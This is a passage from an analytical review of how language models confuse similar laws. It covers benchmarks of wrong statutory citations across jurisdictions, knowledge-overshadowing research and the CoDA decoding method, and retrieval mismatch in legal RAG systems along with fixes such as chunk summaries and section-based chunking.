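Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned responses because the free services limited how many questions a user could send. Of these, 164 came from Nemotron, 153 from GPT-OSS and 55 from Gemini. The questions ran in random order and the responses were spread evenly across laws and languages, so the shortfall probably didn't distort the comparison between the two laws. But it makes the individual figures less reliable. For instance, Gemini's 40% on direct Saudi questions is probably based on about ten answers.

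These models are also much weaker than the best current ones, which can answer questions about a smaller country's law well from memory. In *NitiBench+*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10 on Thai law without a search tool, not far below its 7.78 with one.

### Income limits in 51 jurisdictions

A model's error can be easier to trace to its source when it gives a wrong legal threshold than when it gives a wrong article number. If many jurisdictions set their own threshold, a researcher can look up which of them uses the value the model gave.

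Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the income limits for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The limits are percentages of the federal poverty level and differ from state to state. Feng asked for the limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in the 50 states and the District of Columbia, a total of 153 items. Only the name of the jurisdiction changed within each set of 51 questions. Each model answered every question twice, without tools and with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

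#### How Feng identifies a substitution

Claude gave Indiana's limit for pregnant women as 218% of the poverty level, which is in fact Kentucky's limit. This looks like a substitution, but the number could have another origin. Feng's scoring program therefore compares each answer with the following values in order and stops at the first match:

1. The state's correct current limit.
2. The same limit under the other reporting convention. Medicaid ignores a slice of income worth five percentage points, and published limits may or may not include it.
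3. A limit the same state had in any edition of an official data book from 2018 to 2024.
4. A federal reference figure of 100%, 133% or 138%.
5. Another state's current limit, under either convention.

An answer that matches none of these has no known source. For a substitution to count, the model must also have given the same number both times.

The answer of 218% for Indiana met the test because Indiana had no such value in any year from 2018 to 2025. Claude's answer of 41% for parents in Oklahoma did not meet the test, because although it equals Iowa's current figure, it was also Oklahoma's figure in 2018, so the answer may only have been out of date.

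By this standard, GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's value for 25 of the 153 items, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 10. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's 405% as the limit for infants in New Mexico. Feng also counted substitutions under looser and stricter rules.

| Values of the asked state that rule out a substitution | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct answer | 37 | 47 |
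| Also the other convention and three editions of the data book | 16 | 32 |
| Also every edition from 2018 to 2024 (main result) | 10 | 25 |
| Also any other number in the state's own data-book rows | 8 | 15 |

The loosest count is 4.6 times the strictest for Claude and 3.1 times for GPT. It is inflated because the 51 jurisdictions have only 30 to 36 different values for each limit, so a state's old limit, or its current one under the other convention, is often the same as another state's current limit. A researcher who doesn't have records for the state in the question will count all answers that give these matching limits as coming from another state.

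#### What the counts can and cannot establish

The strict rules may also exclude real substitutions. Claude's 41% for Oklahoma could have come from Iowa, but the program will always classify it as an earlier Oklahoma figure.

Coincidental matches, however, can inflate the count. Of GPT's 40 repeated wrong answers that matched neither the asked state's values nor a federal figure, 25 matched another state and 15 matched nothing. An invented number could easily match some state's value by chance, since there are so many of them, each under two conventions. Feng doesn't estimate how often that would happen. Feng did test whether values that a model knew for one state tended to appear as its answers for others, as the theory of knowledge overshadowing (that familiar facts obscure less familiar ones) might suggest. Feng found no significant effect, but had only 35 suitable states to test.

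The gap between the two models is partly due to how consistently they answer. GPT repeated its answer on 93% of items and Claude on 77%, and an inconsistent answer can't count as a substitution. If one match in two attempts is enough to count, the totals are 34 for GPT and 27 for Claude, which is not a significant difference.

Outdated answers are also a form of conflation. Claude repeatedly gave an outdated limit for 22 items, more than twice the number for which it gave another state's limit. GPT repeatedly gave outdated limits for 16 items. Most of these items were limits for parents, which many states set in dollars, so the equivalent percentage changes every year.

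### One set of facts under three legal systems

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models confuse the legal conclusions that follow from the same facts under the laws of China, California and Germany. For example, if a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, the contract may depend on a guardian's later approval in China. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany, it may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase.

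The benchmark has 6,149 questions on 55 such issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. The wrong options come from templates written for each issue. Some apply another jurisdiction's rule, and others reverse the correct conclusion, apply a rule too broadly or confuse the legal source.

Yang and colleagues set three tasks. In the first, a model answers for one named jurisdiction. In the second, it picks the option that gives the correct conclusions for all three jurisdictions. In the third, it matches each jurisdiction to the right conclusion from a pool. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

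| Model | One jurisdiction, accuracy | Combined option, accuracy | Matching, all three correct | One jurisdiction, citation F1 | Matching, citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 60.6 | 48.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 60.0 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 46.1 | 24.4 |
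| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 52.2 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 89.2 | 12.1 | 50.3 | 18.7 |

The near-perfect scores on the first two tasks partly result from how the team chose the questions. A question entered the benchmark only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on the answer and its legal sources, which probably excluded the hardest ones. Even on these questions, models often reached the right conclusion without citing the right law. GPT-5.6 answered 99.6% of the single-jurisdiction questions correctly, but its citation F1 was only 60.0.

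Yang and colleagues interpret the drop in the matching task as a "binding gap", in which a model recognises the correct conclusions but attaches them to the wrong legal systems. This explanation fits some models better than others. Llama 3.3 70B matched China correctly in 42.4% of the matching questions, Germany in 66.0% and California in 77.8%, so it often got one or two right and misplaced the rest.

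GPT-5.6, by contrast, usually got all three jurisdictions right or all three wrong. It was right about each one in 47–51% of the questions and about all three in 43.7%. A model that confused two legal systems would tend to swap their conclusions and still get the third right. GPT-5.6's citation F1 also fell from 39.3 on the combined task to 18.7 on the matching task, while Claude's barely changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results look similar to GPT-5.6's, even though its predecessor was one of the three models that had to agree on every question.

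If the scorer couldn't use these two models' output on about half the questions, that would explain all of this, so their low scores are weak evidence of legal confusion. Claude Opus 4.8 misplaced at least one conclusion in 13.1% of the matching questions, which is probably a better guide to how strong models perform.

The published errors are broken down by task and jurisdiction but not by type of wrong option, so it is unknown how often models chose a swapped rule. The jurisdiction figures show that smaller models have more trouble with German law. On single-jurisdiction questions, Qwen3-8B scored 94.8% for China, 89.6% for California and 57.1% for Germany.

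### Old and new statutes in China

Models can also choose the wrong law within one country. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the old statutes still govern many disputes about earlier events. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts and claims from judgments issued between 2022 and 2024, then compared the provisions the models chose with those the courts cited.

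Every model scored above 70% when the Civil Code governed the case and below 25% when an older statute did. Depending on the model, 69–94% of the errors were citations of the Civil Code where an older statute applied, and at most 14% were the reverse. These shares depend on the mix of cases. Huang and colleagues took half the cases from each group, and a sample with fewer old-law cases would contain fewer errors of the first kind.

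A model can cite the wrong law in an answer even if it can distinguish the two laws when asked directly. When Huang and colleagues showed models a provision and asked whether it came from the Civil Code or an older statute, the models answered correctly 88–100% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 24% on old-law cases, and 42% when given a short hint about how laws apply over time.

### What each rate counts

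The studies differ in what they count as one case and in what they treat as an error.

| Test | One unit in the denominator | What counts as an error | Does it isolate conflation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal cases | A question about a randomly chosen case | Any wrong answer | No |
| GDPR and Saudi law | A response to a question that names the law | A wrong, non-existent or repealed article | Only in some trap questions |
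| Colombian law | A cited provision or ruling | One that does not exist or does not support the claim | No |
| Medicaid limits | A limit in one state, asked twice | Another state's value, given both times | Yes, apart from coincidences |
| China, California and Germany (matching) | A set of facts with three conclusions to assign | At least one wrong assignment | No, other failures count too |
| Old and new Chinese statutes | A provision that the court or the model selected | A wrong provision or the wrong version of it | Yes, in the breakdown of errors |

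A result can look more or less serious depending on the denominator. GPT-5.6 Sol substituted another state's limit on 25 of Feng's items, which is 16% of the items but 40% of the model's repeated errors. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the shares are 7% and 20%. The share of items measures how often a user would receive another state's limit, and the share of errors measures how much of the model's inaccuracy these substitutions explain.

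Feng's counts come closest to a conflation rate, at 5–16% of items across the two models and the two strictest rules. But they cover only three limits in one programme. The models also gave numbers without citing any law, so the study measures transferred content, not wrong citations.

The rates depend on the choice of questions as much as on the denominator. Traps made up 30% of Alrajeh's benchmark, and half of the Chinese cases involved superseded statutes, so both tests probably contain more opportunities for confusion than everyday use. Yang and colleagues kept only the questions on which three models agreed, which probably had the opposite effect. No team drew a representative sample of the legal questions people ask these models, so none of the rates can be converted into a frequency for ordinary use.

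## Why similar laws blend in a model's memory

Most data protection laws let people see their own data, limit what organisations can do with it and set rules for reporting breaches, often in nearly the same words. If a model's training text covers one of these laws far more than another, the model may answer a question about the less-covered law with a rule from the other. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, named this effect knowledge overshadowing. In their opening example, a model asked for female researchers in deep learning names Yoshua Bengio, a man, because "deep learning" determines the answer and "female" hardly affects it.

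A model can blend similar laws even if every statement in its training text is true. An amalgamated hallucination is a false statement assembled from true ones, and transferred rules and merged claims also fit this description.

### Measuring how far one law overshadows another

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from two sets of true statements that have most of their tokens (words or pieces of words) in common. The tokens in common are the shared tokens, and the ones that differ are the distinguishing tokens. In a legal question, the distinguishing tokens may be only the name of the law. The table below applies these terms to breach notification. The article numbers are real, but the counts are made up for illustration and treat each word as one token.

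| Symbol | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| X_share | Shared tokens | "Which article of the … covers notification of a data breach?" (10 words) |
| x_a, x_b | Distinguishing tokens of the common and the rarer set | "GDPR", "PDPL" |
| Y_a, Y_b | Correct answers | "Article 33", "Article 20" |
| m, n | Number of statements of each kind in the training text | 50,000 and 500 |
| P = m / n | Relative popularity | 100 |
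| L = (length of X_share + length of x_b) / length of x_b | Relative length | (10 + 1) / 1 = 11 |

The recall rate, RR, is the probability that the model gives the common answer where it is right. The hallucination rate, HR, is the probability that it gives the same answer to the question about the rarer law. The relative hallucination rate is the ratio of the two:

R = HR / RR

Suppose a model answers "Article 33" to 90 of 100 questions about the GDPR and to 36 of 100 about the Saudi law. Then R = 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.40. Dividing by the GDPR rate accounts for models that never learned the common answer and so can't misapply it. If R is 1, the model gives that answer equally often for both laws. R doesn't count other mistakes, such as answering "Article 13" for the Saudi law.

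L depends on the user's wording. If the questions use the laws' full names, "Saudi Personal Data Protection Law" and "General Data Protection Regulation", they also share the words "Data Protection". The Saudi question then has 12 shared words and three distinguishing ones, so L falls from 11 to 5.

### The log-linear law

To control P and L exactly, Zhang and colleagues built sentences from randomly chosen tokens. They trained models on up to 19.6 million tokens of this material, with popularity ratios from 2 to 100, length ratios from 1 to 100, and models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). R rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity:

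- R(P) = α log(P / P_c)
- R(L) = β log(L / L_c)
- R(S) = γ log(S / S_c), where S is the number of parameters

The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Under the first equation, going from 10 to 100 times as popular raises R by as much as going from 1 to 10. The line has to flatten eventually, because a model can't give the wrong answer more than 100% of the time. In the 2024 experiments, the rate for Pythia-1B, a small research model, rose by 41 percentage points between ratios of 10 and 25 but by only 5 points between ratios of 50 and 100.

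The popular set in these experiments consisted of many different statements with the same answer, not one statement repeated many times. In one training example, five unrelated events all take place in Dubai and a sixth takes place in Istanbul. The closest legal parallel is therefore a rule that many countries share, such as a 72-hour deadline, and one country that departs from it. The most important open question for the GDPR and the PDPL is whether the same equation applies when training text mentions a single law 100 times as often as another.

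Zhang and colleagues next fine-tuned models on invented facts in ordinary English, covering times, places, gender, negation, arithmetic, logic and altered proverbs. The equations fitted to the random tokens predicted the new error rates with an average relative error of 8.0%, such as predicting 54% when the true rate is 50%. That is impressive for such different material, but the datasets were small and artificial, with known ratios. Nobody can calculate P for the GDPR in a commercial model without access to the model's training text.

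### Evidence from a model with public training data

OLMo-7B's training text, Dolma, is public, so Zhang and colleagues were able to compare the model's answers with it in 2024. They asked the model for people who met two conditions and counted how often each combination appeared in Dolma. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Dolma had 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. A request for male nurses produced several football figures, and there the counts were 112,177 and 5,124.

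The published table lists only five prompts, all of which the model answered incorrectly, and gives no overall error rate. For one prompt, the ratio was just 1.6 to 1. Without correctly answered prompts for comparison, the probe illustrates the effect but doesn't measure how much it depends on frequency.

An example from the 2025 paper is closer to a citation error. When asked who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay. The words the two titles share apparently influenced the answer more than the rest of the title.

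### Over-generalisation and the course of training

Zhang and colleagues explain overshadowing as over-generalisation. A model that sees many statements with one answer learns to connect the shared words to that answer, and the connection then extends to the exception. Their mathematical argument puts a limit on the model's expected error on new statements from the common set:

expected error ≲ training error + 2μC + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

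Here C measures how flexible the model is, μ shrinks as the shared wording gets longer, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails. The last term shrinks as m grows, so the model generalises more reliably from a more popular set. The limit doesn't apply to the rarer set, so the claim that better generalisation about one law leads to more errors about another rests on the experiments.

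In a replication, *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar random-token data and measured the same ratio after each pass through it. The ratio often approached 100% early in training but then fell to 0. At first, the common statements account for most of the model's error, so training mainly corrects those. Once the model has learned them, the exceptions make up a larger share of the remaining error, and training starts to correct them too.

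The researchers also examined the models' attention heads, which control which earlier words influence the next one. As overshadowing faded, heads that focused on the distinguishing token appeared. In one model, a head in the fifth layer passed on the information that led the model to rank the correct answer above the common one. For a few prompts, removing less relevant connections from a 410-million-parameter model restored the right answer.

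These results suggest that a measured R depends partly on when training stops. If so, the constants in the log-linear law reflect the model's stage of training as well as the data. Huang and colleagues suggest that overshadowing persists in large models because their training text is too large and varied for training to sufficiently correct errors on rare statements. A law that appears in a few hundred documents could plausibly remain in that early phase, but the experiments don't test this.

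### Do larger models blend laws more?

Surprisingly, under this law, overshadowing increases with model size. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to larger models compressing information more efficiently and so losing more of the detail that separates a rare fact from a common one. The 2024 results on random tokens give some reason for doubt.

| Model | Parameters | R at 10:1 | R at 100:1 | Average over four ratios |
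|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 46.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 57.4 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 38.9 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 66.3 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 63.4 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | 72.5 | 99.0 | 88.7 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 76.6 | 98.3 | 88.8 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 78.5 | 100.0 | 90.3 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 74.3 | 100.0 | 90.6 |

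Within the Pythia family, the average barely changes between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Much of the apparent size effect comes from comparing Pythia with other families, and Phi-2 scores well above the Pythia model of the same size. The 2025 paper has a related problem, because some of its larger models may have started with knowledge that the smaller ones lacked. It describes all its models as trained from scratch on the random tokens, but the appendix gives the time needed to *fine-tune* Llama-2-7B on them.

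In Huang and colleagues' experiments, larger models began to show overshadowing earlier but also recovered from it faster. A larger model could therefore perform worse or better than a smaller one, depending on when the researchers tested it.

Studies of much larger models find that size helps with rare facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked 8,913 of the references. Accuracy rose with both the number of parameters and the amount of published work on the topic. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open-weight models on 1,400 questions graded by obscurity and found that accuracy rose steadily with the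 logarithm of model size.

These studies don't directly contradict the law, because they count all errors and R counts only one kind. A larger model could make fewer mistakes overall while a greater share of them came from a similar, better-known fact. Size also seems to help less when a false request closely resembles a real one. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a test of code generation, compared two gpt-oss models that differ mainly in size. The larger one hallucinated slightly less often on theoretically impossible requests (26% against 30%) but did no better on plausible names of things that don't exist (80% against 79%).

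None of this work measures R in a current frontier model. For someone choosing a model, the total number of errors matters more than R, and the evidence suggests that larger models make fewer errors. They are still weaker on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 for its references on climate change but 0.43 for those on preventing school dropout in rural areas.

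### CoDA: making the law's name count for more

If the distinguishing words have too little influence, a program can try to strengthen it while the model writes. Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge (CoDA), the method in the 2025 paper, does this without further training:

1. The program runs the model on the full question, X, and records the probability of each possible next token. It keeps only tokens that are at least 1% as likely as the most likely one.
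2. It masks one token of the question at a time to make a shortened question, X′, and runs the model again.
3. For each candidate y that is plausible in both versions, it computes log [p(y | X) / p(y | X′)]. A negative value means that the candidate was more likely without the masked token. The program adds up the negative values and adjusts the total for candidates that are plausible only with the full question. The result indicates whether the model is neglecting the masked token.
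4. Once it has found a neglected token, the program scores each candidate by log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′) and picks the highest. Candidates that were plausible only with the full question get a smaller, fixed deduction.

In a constructed example, the neglected word is "Saudi". With the full question, the model gives "33" a probability of 0.50 and "20" a probability of 0.30, so it would normally answer Article 33. With "Saudi" masked, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.05. Using natural logarithms, "33" scores log(0.50 / 0.70) = −0.34 and "20" scores log(0.30 / 0.05) = 1.79. The program therefore picks Article 20, the answer that depends most on the word "Saudi".

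Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B with three datasets. MemoTrap includes familiar proverbs that the model must finish with an unusual word. NQ-Swap gives the model a passage in which a different name replaces the true answer, and the model should answer from the passage. The third, Overshadowing, is the team's own. The table gives the results behind the headline gains, as the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one.

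| Test | Model | Ordinary decoding | CoDA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | Llama-2 | 28.8 | 41.9 | 13.1 |
| NQ-Swap | Llama-2 | 8.5 | 26.8 | 18.3 |
| Overshadowing, random tokens | Mistral | 21.6 | 49.5 | 27.9 |

These are the largest gains on each dataset. CoDA added 5.5 to 9.2 points on the other MemoTrap tasks. It also lowered Llama-2's scores by 1.8 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and by 1.5 on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. Scores on three other general tests rose slightly.

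CoDA masks every token in turn, which requires an extra run of the model for each one, and it needs token probabilities that many commercial services don't fully provide. It also can't supply a fact that the model never learned. If "Article 20" already has almost no probability, reducing the influence of the GDPR may only promote a different wrong answer.

Repeating the neglected condition in the prompt is easier. The length equation suggests this should help because it lowers L, but when Zhang and colleagues tried it in 2024, the error rate changed by about a tenth at most and sometimes rose. Writing the name of a law twice is therefore unlikely to be a reliable fix.

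### Testing the account on legal errors

The models in Alrajeh's benchmark did far worse on the Saudi law than on the GDPR. Overshadowing predicts more errors on rarer laws, but a model that had read too little about Saudi law would also do worse on it. Checking whether the wrong answers come from the more common law would better distinguish these explanations.

In one respect, the Saudi results go against the overshadowing account. When Alrajeh asked for Saudi articles on rights that the benchmark treats as absent from the Saudi law, none of the 15 responses gave the GDPR's article number. Overshadowing should be strongest here, because the training text should contain no correct Saudi answer to compete with the European one.

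The sample is small, though. Models declined to name an article in half of all the Saudi trap responses, so perhaps only seven or eight of these 15 contained a number. With so few, the true rate of carrying over a GDPR number could be as high as a third. The reported check also covers only the traps. If a model answered "Article 33" to a direct question about breach notification, that would suggest the GDPR, but the Saudi law also has an Article 33, so the answer would look like any other wrong citation.

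The models' wrong citations show one hint of European influence. The Saudi articles they wrongly cited most often were Articles 13 and 7, which cover information duties and consent, respectively, in both the Saudi law and the GDPR. Text about either law would therefore strengthen the link between these numbers and data protection. With only two articles, the match may be a coincidence.

The results of the test on old and new Chinese statutes fit overshadowing better, since in most errors the models gave the Civil Code's rule when asked about an older statute. That would follow if their training data covered the Code more heavily, but the Code's newness could also explain it. Feng found no significant sign of overshadowing in the Medicaid limits.

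### Other explanations for blending

A limited-storage account fits the Saudi errors better. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 4,096 subjects with 16 random facts each. They found that a model can store a subject as a mixture of all its facts, with a separate component that selects the fact needed to answer the question. When they made the models too small to keep the facts apart, 78–84% of errors were other facts about the right subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. The correct answer was usually among the model's next most likely answers.

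In the Saudi case, the law is the subject and each topic it regulates is a kind of fact. A model with this problem would find the right law and then choose the wrong article, which is what most of the Saudi errors look like. The experiment used random, equally frequent facts, so it shows that facts can blend even when none is more popular than another. Ravfogel and colleagues have not tested whether errors in full-sized language models arise the same way.

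Similarity alone may also cause laws to blend. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on factual questions fell from 100% to 11.3% as the training text contained more facts with similar meanings. On this account, two obscure laws with nearly identical wording could blend even if neither dominates the training text. Overshadowing predicts that a model will mainly give details of the more common law when asked about the rarer one, so testing pairs of equally rare laws could help to separate the two explanations.

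A third possibility is that the model has stored the right rule but fails to recall it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appeared. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. When it answered without reasoning first, it recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited.

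This is compatible with overshadowing, since a common rule could block access to a rarer one that the model has also stored. The Chinese results also fit this explanation, because models that cited the wrong statute could usually identify a provision's statute when given its text. But article numbers in a foreign statute are probably harder to store than facts from Wikipedia, so some of the Saudi errors may still reflect missing knowledge.

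When models designed to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Alrajeh turned reasoning off for Gemini 2.5 Flash to make the conditions more uniform, and Feng also tested models with little or no reasoning. The error rates they reported may therefore be higher than users would see with reasoning on.

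## When the search step returns text from the wrong law

Giving a model the text of the law should prevent many memory errors, but only if the search step finds the right law. Laws on the same subject share much of their wording, and the usual way of preparing them for search leaves most passages without the law's name.

### How a passage loses the name of its law

A standard retrieval system works in four steps:

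1. A program cuts each document into chunks of a few hundred characters, at paragraph or sentence breaks where possible.
2. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. When a user asks a question, the same model converts it into a vector q, and the program compares q with the vector c of every chunk. The usual measure is cosine similarity, cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|), which is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.
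4. The program passes the k chunks with the highest scores to the language model, which sees nothing else from the collection.

A law's full name usually appears in the title, and the rest of the text uses "this Law" or "this Regulation" instead. The embedding model processes each chunk separately, so the vector for a chunk from the middle of the law can't reflect a name that appears only on the first page.

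The 72-hour rules in the GDPR and the Saudi implementing regulation are nearly the same, so the two chunks get nearly the same vector if their titles are left out. A question about Saudi Arabia contains the word "Saudi", but there may be nothing in either chunk for that word to match.

Two versions of one law are even harder to tell apart. *VersionRAG* (2025), a paper on searching documents that change over time, notes that consecutive versions of an act contain nearly identical text and that an amendment may only redefine a term or insert a subsection.

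### Document-level retrieval mismatch

*Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often search returns text from the wrong document. Its metric, document-level retrieval mismatch, is the share of the top k chunks that come from a document other than the one containing the answer.

Suppose a user asks how soon a company must report a breach under Saudi rules. The answer is in the implementing regulation, and the search returns these five chunks (the scores are made up):

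| Rank | Source of the chunk | Similarity | From the right document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GDPR, Article 33 | 0.86 | No |
| 2 | Saudi implementing regulation, Article 24 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 3 | GDPR, Recital 85 | 0.82 | No |
| 4 | Saudi Personal Data Protection Law, Article 20 | 0.80 | No |
| 5 | GDPR, Article 34 | 0.78 | No |

The mismatch is 4/5, or 80%, even though the model has received the passage it needs. The measure also scores Article 20 of the Saudi law, which contains the duty to report, the same as the GDPR. A high mismatch therefore gives the model more opportunities to conflate sources, but the model can still answer correctly.

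Reuter and colleagues used LegalBench-RAG, a benchmark of 6,858 questions about general contracts, merger agreements, non-disclosure agreements and mobile app privacy policies. Each answer is an exact span of characters in one document, so a program can score the search without a language model. The researchers cut the documents into 500-character chunks with no overlap and ranked them by cosine similarity.

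When the search covered 362 non-disclosure agreements, more than 95% of the chunks it returned came from the wrong agreement. Chunks picked at random would be wrong about 99.7% of the time, so the search did only somewhat better than chance. One question named the company Evelozcity and asked whether its agreement let the recipient independently develop similar information. The top result was the heading of another company's agreement.

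Some mismatch is unavoidable when k, the number of chunks retrieved, is large. The tests used values of k up to 64. At that setting, if an agreement is only 20 chunks long, at least 44 of the retrieved chunks must come from other documents.

### What the wrong passages do to citations

*Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* tested how irrelevant passages affect a model's citations. A small Gemini model answered 300 questions from entrance exams for legal trainees and named the legal basis for each answer. The search collection held 82,508 articles from 1,133 acts.

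| Articles given to the model | Questions with the correct article cited |
|---|---|
| None | 47.0% |
| Random articles from the whole collection | 25.3% |
| Random articles from the right act | 37.7% |
| The correct article | 70.3% |

Giving the model random articles, nearly all from other acts, cut its accuracy almost in half compared with giving it none. Even random articles from the right act lowered accuracy by 9.3 points. Real search results would resemble the correct article more closely than random ones do, which could make them more useful or more misleading.

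### Adding a summary to every chunk

Reuter and colleagues restore the missing context before indexing. They use a language model to summarize each document in about 150 characters, then add that summary to the start of every chunk from the document. For the Evelozcity agreement, the summary named the company and described the agreement's purpose. With the summary attached, the search found the right agreement and one of the two passages that answered the question.

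Across the four collections, the summaries roughly halved the mismatch. With them, it averaged 19.3% over seven values of k from 1 to 64, which implies about 40% without them. On average, only 11.0% of the text retrieved with summaries belonged to the correct passage (precision), and the search retrieved 41.8% of the correct passage (recall). Both scores were higher than with ordinary chunks, whose scores the paper plots without giving figures.

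With larger chunks of 800 characters and the same short summaries, mismatch rose to 35.0%, perhaps partly because the summary made up less of each chunk. Another test added BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words. When keywords counted for three-quarters of the score, mismatch fell slightly to 18.2%, but recall also fell, to 36.6%. Keywords helped to match a company's name in the summary but were less useful for finding the right clause.

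#### Generic and expert summaries

Two legal experts helped design a more detailed prompt for the summaries. For non-disclosure agreements, it specified features that distinguish one agreement from another, such as the parties, the duration and the governing law. Surprisingly, the generic summaries gave better results overall.

The Evelozcity question shows one way this can happen. The expert version mentioned vehicle prototypes, a five-year term and California law. With it, the search found the right agreement but returned the opening paragraph, which didn't help answer the question. Reuter and colleagues suggest that specific details like these match fewer questions, or that a small embedding model can't fit so much information into one vector.

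A law may need only a short label, since its title and country already distinguish it from most others. *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports similar evidence from tests of metadata, or descriptive labels, on the repetitive filings that companies make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The company name and year helped most in identifying the right filing, while section titles mainly helped to locate the chunk within it.

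#### From contracts to statutes

Reuter and colleagues did not use statutes or regulations in any of their tests. Different acts often cover different subjects, so they may be easier to tell apart than hundreds of non-disclosure agreements. In the Polish collection, combined keyword and embedding search put at least one article from the right act in the top ten results for 90.5% of questions. But every exam question named its act, whereas users often don't know which law applies.

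Laws of different states on the same subject would resemble the agreements more closely. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) has 6,853 yes-or-no questions on the housing law of particular US states and a pool of about 1.8 million statutes. Measuring how many of the top chunks retrieved for these questions come from another state would show how serious the problem is for legislation.

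### Keeping legal sections whole

A chunk can also lose its context when the program splits a provision. *StrucChunk* (Singh, Tripathi and Singh, 2026) instead cuts at the boundaries of sections and articles. It keeps a section whole unless the section greatly exceeds the size limit, and starts each chunk with a label such as "GDPR > Chapter II > Article 6". It also adds short summaries of provisions that the section refers to.

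The label matters even within one law. India's Code of Civil Procedure has 51 Orders, each with its own numbered rules, so "Rule 1" is ambiguous without the Order number. The table shows how often the right section appeared among the top five results when Singh and colleagues searched each law separately. Both columns show results from combined keyword and embedding search.

| Law | Ordinary chunks | StrucChunk |
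|---|---|---|
| Indian Code of Criminal Procedure | 55.7% | 80.4% |
| Indian Code of Civil Procedure | 15.8% | 25.9% |
| GDPR | 81.8% | 86.8% |

These tests can't reveal confusion between laws, because each search covered only one law. The team also wrote the questions with AI assistance and labelled the answers itself. A law graduate checked 100 of the labels on the Indian codes, but the paper has a placeholder where the level of agreement should be.

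On LegalBench-RAG, StrucChunk appears to double recall:

| Method | Chunks retrieved | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chunks | 8 | 23.6% | 3.9% |
| StrucChunk | 8 | 48.2% | 2.1% |
| Ordinary chunks | 32 | 43.6% | 1.9% |

The comparison at eight chunks is misleading because StrucChunk's chunks are longer. Judging by the recall and precision figures, it retrieved almost four times as much text, about as much as 32 ordinary chunks. Compared with 32 ordinary chunks, its advantage in recall shrinks from 24.6 points to 4.6. Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from retrieving more text, though Singh and colleagues reasonably argue that a complete provision is more useful to a model than a fragment.

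Only the Thai test in the study required the search to choose among many laws. It had 3,730 questions on 36 financial laws. The search returned the right section in its top five results for 59.4% of questions with fixed-size chunks and 86.1% with one chunk per section. Adding the law's name and the summaries of related provisions gave 85.6%.

Most of the gain from using whole sections comes from how the test scores long sections. It automatically marked the fixed-size method wrong on 1,105 questions because the relevant section was too long to fit in one chunk. On the other questions, the fixed-size method found the right section 84.5% of the time.

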